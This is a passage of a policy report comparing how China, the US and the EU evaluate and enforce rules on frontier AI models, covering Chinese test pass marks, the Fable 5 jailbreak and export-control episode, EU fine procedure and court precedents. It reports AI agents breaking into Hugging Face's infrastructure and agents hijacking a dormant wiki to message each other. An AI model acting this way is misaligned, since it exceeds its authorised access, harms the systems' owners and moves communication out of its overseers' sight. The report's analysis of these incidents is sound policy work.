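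The provider then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider submits the assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the file and try out the service, sometimes with help from technical institutes. They then pass the application to the national office, which reviews it again and makes a decision. Approved services go on a public list. An app that only calls a model someone else has registered goes through a lighter provincial procedure.

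The authorities can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and to give them technical help. They do not always explain their own decisions fully. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that his company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies for advice, and passed on its second attempt. He said the process took months.

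### What the Chinese standard measures

The figures below come from TC260-003, and the national standard largely carries them over.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
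| Questions the service should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The general test bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to specialised services such as medical advice.

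Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can choose how to distribute the other 870. A provider that knows where its model is weak could put most of those 870 on other risks, though officials who ask their own questions may still find the weakness.

The limit on refusals is good test design, because without it a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The questions a chatbot must answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive word.

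### Content control and dangerous capabilities

These tests mostly measure whether a service gives acceptable answers. A chatbot passes if it refuses a request to break into a company's network. The assessor does not have to give the model hacking tools, test a version without safeguards, or otherwise find out whether it could have broken in. A model with no dangerous abilities could fail because of what it wrote about politics.

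There is some overlap, since questions about terrorism may include requests for help with explosives, and a service that refuses them has at least a basic safeguard. But the pass mark suits content moderation better than protection against a determined attacker. At a 5% failure rate, an attacker would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in 20 independent tries.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that offers its chatbot to the public in China, suggests that testing a registered service can reveal little about a model that anyone can download. When testers used a common jailbreak, the company's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI ran the downloadable model without the filters that surround the Chinese service, so the result doesn't show that the service would have failed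 the Chinese tests.

Chinese officials are aware of the other risks. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

The number of applications also limits how thoroughly officials can examine each service. The Cyberspace Administration registered 238 services in 2024, more than four a week. Testing them all would have taken about 570 full-time scientists, assuming, as earlier, that a full assessment in five risk areas takes 100 person-weeks. Many of the services were probably too weak to need a full assessment, but the standard has no equivalent of the EU's compute threshold to identify those that did.

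### The American voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

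Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, although press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. If the partners got a model two weeks before the public, the government could have it 44 days before the public launch.

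This part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, and the order gives nobody rights they could enforce in court. Its test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model for that reason. The American test is therefore narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk, but closer to a test of dangerous capability than anything in the Chinese standard.

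### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private organisations, for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had notified the government of the launch several times and officials had not objected.

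Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way round some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to two sources quoted by Fortune (2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

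At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

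In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials say Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order. That complaint is hard to assess because the order was ten days old and agencies had another 50 days to produce the framework it called for. Anthropic could have delayed its launch as a courtesy, but it had no finished procedure to follow.

### What technical evidence the government had

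The public knows of five pieces of evidence, and most of the detail comes from Anthropic.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What the public has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a jailbreak in Fable 5 | Amazon | Descriptions by Anthropic and the press |
| Tests of the same tasks on other models | Anthropic | Which models succeeded |
| Evaluation of the risk of spreading the models | The Commerce Department, apparently CAISI | That officials say it exists |
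| Tests of Fable's old and new safeguards | CAISI | Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion |
| Assessment of "diversion risks" | The Commerce Department | Its conclusions |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Amazon report. The researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit reproduced the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

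If that is right, the finding was poor evidence that Fable gave attackers anything new. Assessors should make this kind of comparison early when they examine any jailbreak, since a model adds little risk by doing what other models on the market already do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without Amazon's report. A narrow jailbreak might also be the first sign of a wider one, which would have been a reason to investigate further and perhaps to ask for a short pause.

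The government says it had more evidence than Amazon's report. At a House hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

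Both accounts might be accurate. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong while the department decided that even a small chance of misuse was too much for a model with these abilities. Or CAISI may have formed its opinion only after 12 June. The department could settle the matter by publishing the date and main conclusions of the evaluation it relied on, without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

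Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The word "entirely" may be unfair if CAISI had done a serious evaluation. The point about thresholds is stronger, because officials probably had no agreed limit for Fable to exceed on 12 June, when the order's classified process was not due until 1 August.

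### A legal question the evidence did not answer

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it now needs an export licence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

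It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that people can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a real danger but one that has little to do with the jailbreak Amazon found. To support the letter on its stated grounds, evaluators would have had to show that foreign military intelligence services could make unacceptable use of the models.

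In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked what the factual basis for the military-intelligence claim was, which evaluations the department had used, and who had carried them out (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested those models by the same standard. These questions are worth asking about any finding that a model is too dangerous to sell.

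### The return of the models and the launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong people, and decided that the safeguards were appropriate. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day, after most customers had been without it for 19 days.

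Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. In a letter quoted by the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He used the word "approve" even though the government's own order disclaims any licensing requirement.

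A high success rate against one technique is little evidence of success against others. The dispute was about one narrow flaw, but the conditions for lifting the controls went well beyond repairing it. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it released present and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

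OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. It said it was starting, at the government's request, with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the Axios report cited a test result to justify the 12-day delay.

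The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing. The think tank is a regular critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports the licensing argument. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

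An article in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. So far, companies have had good reasons not to test that prediction. Anthropic negotiated, and OpenAI agreed to a request that it could in theory have refused. If companies keep cooperating, courts may have few chances to decide whether the government can force them to.

### What the administration has withheld

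The final framework is dated 31 July, but the administration has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is still unknown which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI and the AI Office, because an American company might have promised Washington not to let them test a model early.

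Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The administration declined to produce key ones despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld in full all 30 records listed in the index it supplied on 30 October. The records total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework.

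For the framework, the government cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications. There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since publishing them risks contamination and might teach attackers something. These reasons apply less to the rules on which models to test, how long the review lasts and how a company can respond. The exemption for internal communications also seems a poor fit for a finished document that companies are expected to follow.

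A Semafor columnist offers another explanation, that the government has little to hide because methods for evaluating these models are still so immature. That may well be true. Seven pages are enough to set out a procedure but not a serious set of tests, so if one exists, it must be somewhere else. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the government is protecting a good method or does not yet have one.

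### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often months, before launch | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners; 12 days from preview to clearance for GPT-5.6 |
| Leverage | A covered service cannot lawfully launch without approval | No formal licence, but a threat of export controls and penalties |
| Secrecy | Public standard; private test questions and results | Unpublished framework, classified tests |
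| Appeal | Usually correct the problem and apply again | No rights under the order; negotiation or a lawsuit on other grounds |
| Checks by outsiders | Can apply the public standard to a released service with their own questions | Can test a released model, but not against the government's threshold |

China's procedure is slower but more predictable. A start-up can read the standard, build a test bank and estimate whether it will pass, though officials may then ask for something else. An American developer has to ask the government whether its model crosses a classified threshold. The American process has been faster for the few models known to have gone through it, and it could stay fast if only a handful of companies build models capable enough to qualify.

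Both countries offer a company little chance of a quick, independent appeal. Chinese law allows people to challenge official decisions, but a company that needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval for its next service will hesitate to sue it. In the United States, Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review, so challengers must rely on narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech, a company other than Anthropic, brought such a case on 23 June. The European Commission, by contrast, must show a provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine.

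Outsiders can partly check the Chinese result despite the secrecy of the process. They can write 1,000 questions covering the 31 risks, put them to a registered chatbot and compare its score with the 90% pass mark. They may disagree with the Cyberspace Administration about which answers are acceptable, particularly on politics, but they know what it was trying to measure. All they know about the American decisions is that the subject was cyber capability.

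### Why strong leverage does not establish sound evaluation

A company obeys an order backed by criminal penalties whether or not the tests behind it were accurate. Suppose a government reviews 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, and blocks every one that fails its test. A good test might catch eight of the ten and wrongly fail two of the 90 safe models. A poor one might also catch eight but wrongly fail 18. Four in five of the models blocked under the good test would be dangerous, compared with fewer than one in three under the poor test.

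If every company complied, no blocked model would reach the market, and both governments could claim complete success in enforcement. Both would also have let two dangerous models through. Someone could tell the tests apart only by examining the blocked models, which customers and independent researchers can't use. A government with great power over releases can therefore repeat the same mistake for longer than an institute that has to persuade people with its evidence.

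Leverage helps government testers get access to models. After June, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. But the testers still need enough time, suitable tasks and a threshold set in advance.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for part of that threshold and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. A government could use such a scale to explain why it acted on one jailbreak and ignored another, but it should set the cut-off itself because the companies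 drafting the scale sell AI models.

Officials could also let someone outside the administration examine the evidence without publishing it. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick offered to meet in a classified setting. A panel of scientists with security clearances could examine the evidence more thoroughly by rerunning Amazon's prompts on Fable and several weaker models. This would take days and would show whether the government had withdrawn a dangerous model or an ordinary one.

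## From technical finding to a sanction that survives challenge

When the European Commission fines a provider, the provider can ask the EU's courts to cancel the decision, and its experts will look for weaknesses in the tests behind it. The AI Office therefore needs evidence that will still convince judges years later, when the model may no longer be on sale.

### The steps from suspicion to a fine

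Suppose the Office suspects that a provider released a model without properly assessing whether it could break into company networks. The case could go through nine steps, and scientists would have work to do at each one.

| Step | What happens | What scientists do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | An incident report, complaint, press story or panel alert reaches the Office | Judge whether the reported behaviour is plausible and serious |
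| Request for information | The provider must supply documents and answers | Write precise questions and notice what the answers leave out |
| Evaluation | The Office or its appointed experts test the model | Run the tests, or check the experts' work |
| Dialogue and commitments | The provider may offer safeguards, which the Commission can make binding | Try to get round the safeguards |
| Opening of proceedings | The Commission starts a case that may end in a fine | Advise which charges the evidence can support |
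| Preliminary findings | The Commission sends the provider its case in writing | Check every technical claim and its stated uncertainty |
| Reply | The provider answers and submits its own evidence | Repeat disputed tests and answer the provider's experts |
| Decision | The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine | Make sure the text claims no more than the tests showed |
| Court review | The provider asks the courts to cancel the decision | Help the lawyers explain the tests |

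The safety unit has about 40 people for this work. According to Soares, the Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Article 5 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission request information, evaluate a model or request measures without first opening proceedings. Some cases need no evaluation, because refusing a request is itself grounds for a fine. The Commission can prove the refusal by showing only its own letter and that the deadline was missed.

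Under Article 6, the Commission must close proceedings by a formal decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen them if the provider breaks its commitments, if the agreed measures don't work, if the provider's information was misleading, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The Office therefore has to keep testing after proceedings close.

The Commission has five years from the conduct, or from the end of a continuing infringement, to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. This gives lawyers ample time, but after two years the provider may no longer run the model that scientists need to test.

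### Blocking a model before the case opens

Article 5 also allows interim measures before proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

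In-house scientists would be particularly valuable here, since the Commission would have little time to recruit anyone else. They would also have to show more than a model's dangerous ability. If a model broke into a test network but its provider had carefully assessed the risk and told the Office about it, the infringement would be hard to identify.

The legal basis for these measures looks fragile. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which set out the Commission's main powers over these models, do not mention interim measures, and a provider would probably argue that an implementing regulation cannot create a power the Act lacks. None of the Act's four grounds for a fine mentions disobeying an interim measure either. Until a court settles the point, the Commission would be safer using Article 93, which expressly covers restricting or withdrawing a model.

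### What the provider sees and how it replies

After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the provider can ask for more time. The reply may run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words. Annexes that only contain evidence do not count toward this limit, so a company could attach the logs of a thousand test runs. Article 7 sets no deadline for the Commission to review them, but a small team could spend months doing so.

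Under Article 8, the provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. The provider itself gets every document those findings mention, with business secrets redacted. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider normally see the other documents too, without redactions. They may have to read some documents at the Commission's premises, and they are not allowed to tell the provider what they have read.

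These rules protect other companies' secrets, but they keep some of the evidence from the provider's engineers, who know the model best. The outside experts who can see that evidence may never have worked with the model. They have one week to ask the Commission for a version they can show their client. A provider that loses may well argue in court that it could not defend itself properly.

If the Office's findings rest on 50 attempts to take over test networks, the provider's experts will want to see the tasks, the scaffold and the logs. The Commission's internal documents are exempt from the right of access, but judges are unlikely to accept a fine based on a test that the defence could not examine. The Office should therefore assume that it will not be able to test that company's models secretly with those tasks again, and keep a second set in reserve.

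Article 9 could also discourage outsiders from helping. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case agrees that the provider's side may get access to them under Article 8. AISI, or an evaluator that depends on the provider for its next test, might hesitate to volunteer its logs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first real candidate for this procedure is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It said it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend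 and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response "has been silence". But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from late August, links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Benifei's complaint and that report could both be true if the notification followed the blog post. The notification's date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

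OpenAI's record of reporting other incidents is mixed. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI filed a report on this, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems" when the Commission answered Euractiv's questions, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

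The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the provider has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois are also unclear, and LawAI could not say with confidence whether the break-in triggered them. An Office that depends on such reports will miss some cases, which is one reason to have staff who test models without waiting for an incident.

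### The first formal requests

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 31 July | The Commission says it is in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to providers |
| By 9 October | The Commission requests information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |
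| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are in preparation |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing the two companies' replies |

The first requests must have been sent before 29 August, the date some accounts give, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The 29th was also a Saturday. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August. The later date may come from press coverage, which continued into September. That month, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) carried a statement by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen.

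In its August requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no such questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

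The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. The AI Act does not make this distinction and allows a fine for ignoring any formal request. The Commission still seems to be giving companies a second chance, since Euractiv reports that it would repeat an unanswered request before imposing a fine.

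The October requests were about the break-ins themselves. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests by 9 October. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel contributed its questions only after its special meeting that day, so there was probably more than one round of requests.

No compulsory evaluation or fine has followed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. Meanwhile, the EU has obtained access to at least one model, Anthropic's Mythos, which the company agreed in June to share after months of requests, according to The Next Web.

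### Whether the Act covers a test that went wrong

If the Commission opens a case, the first dispute will probably be about the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them.

The Commission has two reasonable answers. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A provider would reply that it had planned a sandbox test and that an accident does not make it a real-world test.

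Scientists can narrow this dispute but cannot decide it. If they found from logs that the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe, or a slightly different one, the research exemption would look much weaker. They could also trace which systems the agents reached. The Commission asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU, presumably because systemic risk under the Act has to be significant for the EU market.

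### How EU courts review technical judgements

A provider has about two months to challenge a decision before the General Court, and the losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Judges can set the fine at whatever level they think right. When they review the finding behind it, they decide questions of law for themselves and check the facts closely, but they overturn complex technical assessments only for a manifest error.

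EU courts defer only partly to the Commission's technical judgments. In the *Tetra Laval* merger case of 2005, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. Judges would probably not choose between two reasonable ways of estimating a model's success rate, but they would ask why the Commission had ignored one that gave a very different answer.

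Science-based decisions sometimes fail this review. In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's classification of certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected carcinogens. The EU's expert committee had relied on a rat study, and it judged whether the dose had overloaded the rats' lungs using a particle density that ignored how the particles clump together. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

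Dyson won a similar argument about test conditions in 2018, when the General Court annulled the EU's energy-labelling rules for vacuum cleaners because testers ran the machines with empty dust containers, although legislators had asked for results that reflected normal use. A provider could attack an evaluation in the same way if the Office's test network had no defenders, since every real company has them.

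The Commission can also lose a case through poor record-keeping. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million competition fine against the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not kept proper notes of meetings and calls with other companies. The AI Office prefers informal dialogue, so its scientists need to write down what engineers tell them, even in a friendly call. They also need to finish their tests before the decision, because the court judges it on the reasons the Commission gave at the time, and the Commission cannot use better tests run afterwards to justify it.

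### Intel's €1.06 billion fine

In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, then a record, for abusing its dominance in computer processors. Intel had given computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. It had also paid some of them to delay or cancel products that used chips from its rival AMD.

To show that the rebates could shut out competitors, the Commission asked whether a rival as efficient as Intel could have matched them without losing money. In a hypothetical case, a computer maker buys 100 chips at €100 each and gets €10 off every chip if it buys only from Intel, so it pays €9,000. The rival can realistically win only 20 of those sales, because the computer maker needs Intel's chips for its other products. If the computer maker switches those 20, it loses the rebate and pays Intel €8,000 for the other 80. The rival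 can therefore charge at most €1,000 for its 20 chips, or €50 each. If a chip costs €60 to make, a rival as efficient as Intel would lose money at that price.

Now suppose the rival could win 30 sales. The computer maker would pay Intel €7,000, leaving €2,000 for the rival's 30 chips, or about €67 each, and the rival would make a profit. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the rival can win more than 25% of sales, a share nobody can observe directly.

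The General Court upheld the fine in 2014 without relying on this calculation, because it considered such rebates illegal by their nature. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2017. It held that the General Court had to examine Intel's objections to the calculation, because the calculation had played an important part in the Commission's decision. The General Court did so in 2022 and found errors throughout. Some of these errors have close equivalents in model evaluation.

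| Flaw in the Intel decision | Comparable flaw in a model evaluation |
|---|---|
| The Commission had not proved its estimate of how much of Dell's business a rival could win | The Office cannot justify the skill and budget it assumed for an attacker |
| The analysis for HP did not cover the whole period of the alleged abuse | Tests of one version have to support a finding about three |
| The Commission applied results for NEC from one quarter to a much longer period | Results from ten test networks have to stand for all company networks |

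The court gave Intel the benefit of any remaining doubt. It left the finding about the payments to delay products in place, but annulled the whole fine because it could not tell how much of it was for those payments. The Commission lost its appeal in 2024. It had already imposed a new fine of €376 million for the payments. In December 2025, more than 16 years after the original decision, the General Court cut the new fine to about €237 million, which is 22% of the original fine.

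The case shows the risk of weak analysis, but it also gives regulators an incentive to avoid technical analysis altogether. The Commission had argued that it did not need the calculation, and including it gave Intel something to attack. An AI Office that took this lesson too far would pursue only late reports and refused requests, which are easy to prove, and leave dangerous models alone. It would do better to bring both kinds of charge and state a separate fine for each, so that one can survive if the other fails.

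The Intel case is not typical either. In 2024, for example, the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion competition fine against Google. The Intel analysis also had to estimate what a hypothetical rival could have done, whereas evaluators can observe and log a model breaking into a network. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability should therefore be easier to defend than the Commission's rebate calculation. Whether the provider should have discovered that ability is a question closer to Intel, because it depends on what a competent tester would have done.

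### What better evidence adds to a fine

A simple model shows why the strength of the evidence matters before anyone has broken a rule:

expected fine = probability of detection × probability that the finding survives × fine

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion. If the Office detects 20% of infringements and half of its findings survive in court, the expected value of that fine is 0.20 × 0.50 × €3 billion = €300 million. If better evidence raises the survival rate to 80%, the expected value rises to €480 million. These detection and survival rates are illustrative, and nobody yet knows the real ones.

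A company that could save €400 million by skipping safety work would profit from doing so in the first case but not the second. Better detection can also make skipping it unprofitable.

| Detection | Survival in court | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | €300 million |
| 20% | 80% | €480 million |
| 32% | 50% | €480 million |
| 32% | 80% | €768 million |

The same scientists can improve both numbers, because someone who knows how to test a model will also notice suspicious answers more often. They are therefore a better investment than the second row alone suggests.

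The model assumes the Commission pursues every infringement it detects, which is doubtful. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, according to Soares. If political pressure stopped half of all cases, the €480 million would fall to €240 million, less than the company faced before the evidence improved.

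A fine can also survive in part, as 22% of Intel's did. Delay reduces a fine's cost to the company. A company that discounts future costs at 8% a year would treat a €3 billion fine due in five years as a cost of about €2 billion today.

The model also omits some of the pressure on a provider. An order to withdraw an AI model could cost more than the fine. If the AI model earned €10 million a day in the EU, 60 days off the market would cost €600 million. A court challenge would not automatically suspend the order. A formal investigation can also frighten customers and investors long before any decision, and they may not return even if the provider later wins in court.

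The Commission's reputation is also at stake. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". If the Commission loses its first case, other providers will expect to win theirs and will have less reason to offer commitments or answer questions fully. The first case therefore justifies more careful testing than the size of the fine alone would, even if that means opening it a few months later.

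## Evidence from other regulated industries

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI for only four months and has not yet fined a provider or compelled an evaluation. California's law has applied for less than a year. Nobody can yet say whether providers behave differently when a regulator has its own scientists, or whether such a regulator wins more cases. China has reviewed AI services for longer but does not publish the test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews made the services safer.

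Most of the evidence therefore has to come from older industries, where researchers can sometimes compare an official finding with an independent measurement. Two of the studies below are randomised experiments, and the rest are historical cases in which several factors differed at once, as the table shows.

| Case | Who did the technical work | Who paid | Access | Power behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
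| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Private auditors | The factory or, in the experiment, a central fund | Visits by appointment | Closure, loss of electricity and water |
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | University researchers, then a state laboratory | A non-profit, then the state | Ordinary cars | Refusal to certify new models, penalties |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Boeing | Full for Boeing's employees, partial for the regulator | Refusal to certify the aircraft |
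| Large online platforms in the EU | The Commission's scientists and case teams | The EU, partly through fees on platforms | The public service, plus data the Commission demands | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an annual report by an outside auditor to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. The Board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It could also decertify auditors who filed false reports.

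The plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements. The Board distrusted the reports and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the Board. The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit by a private firm. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

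- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
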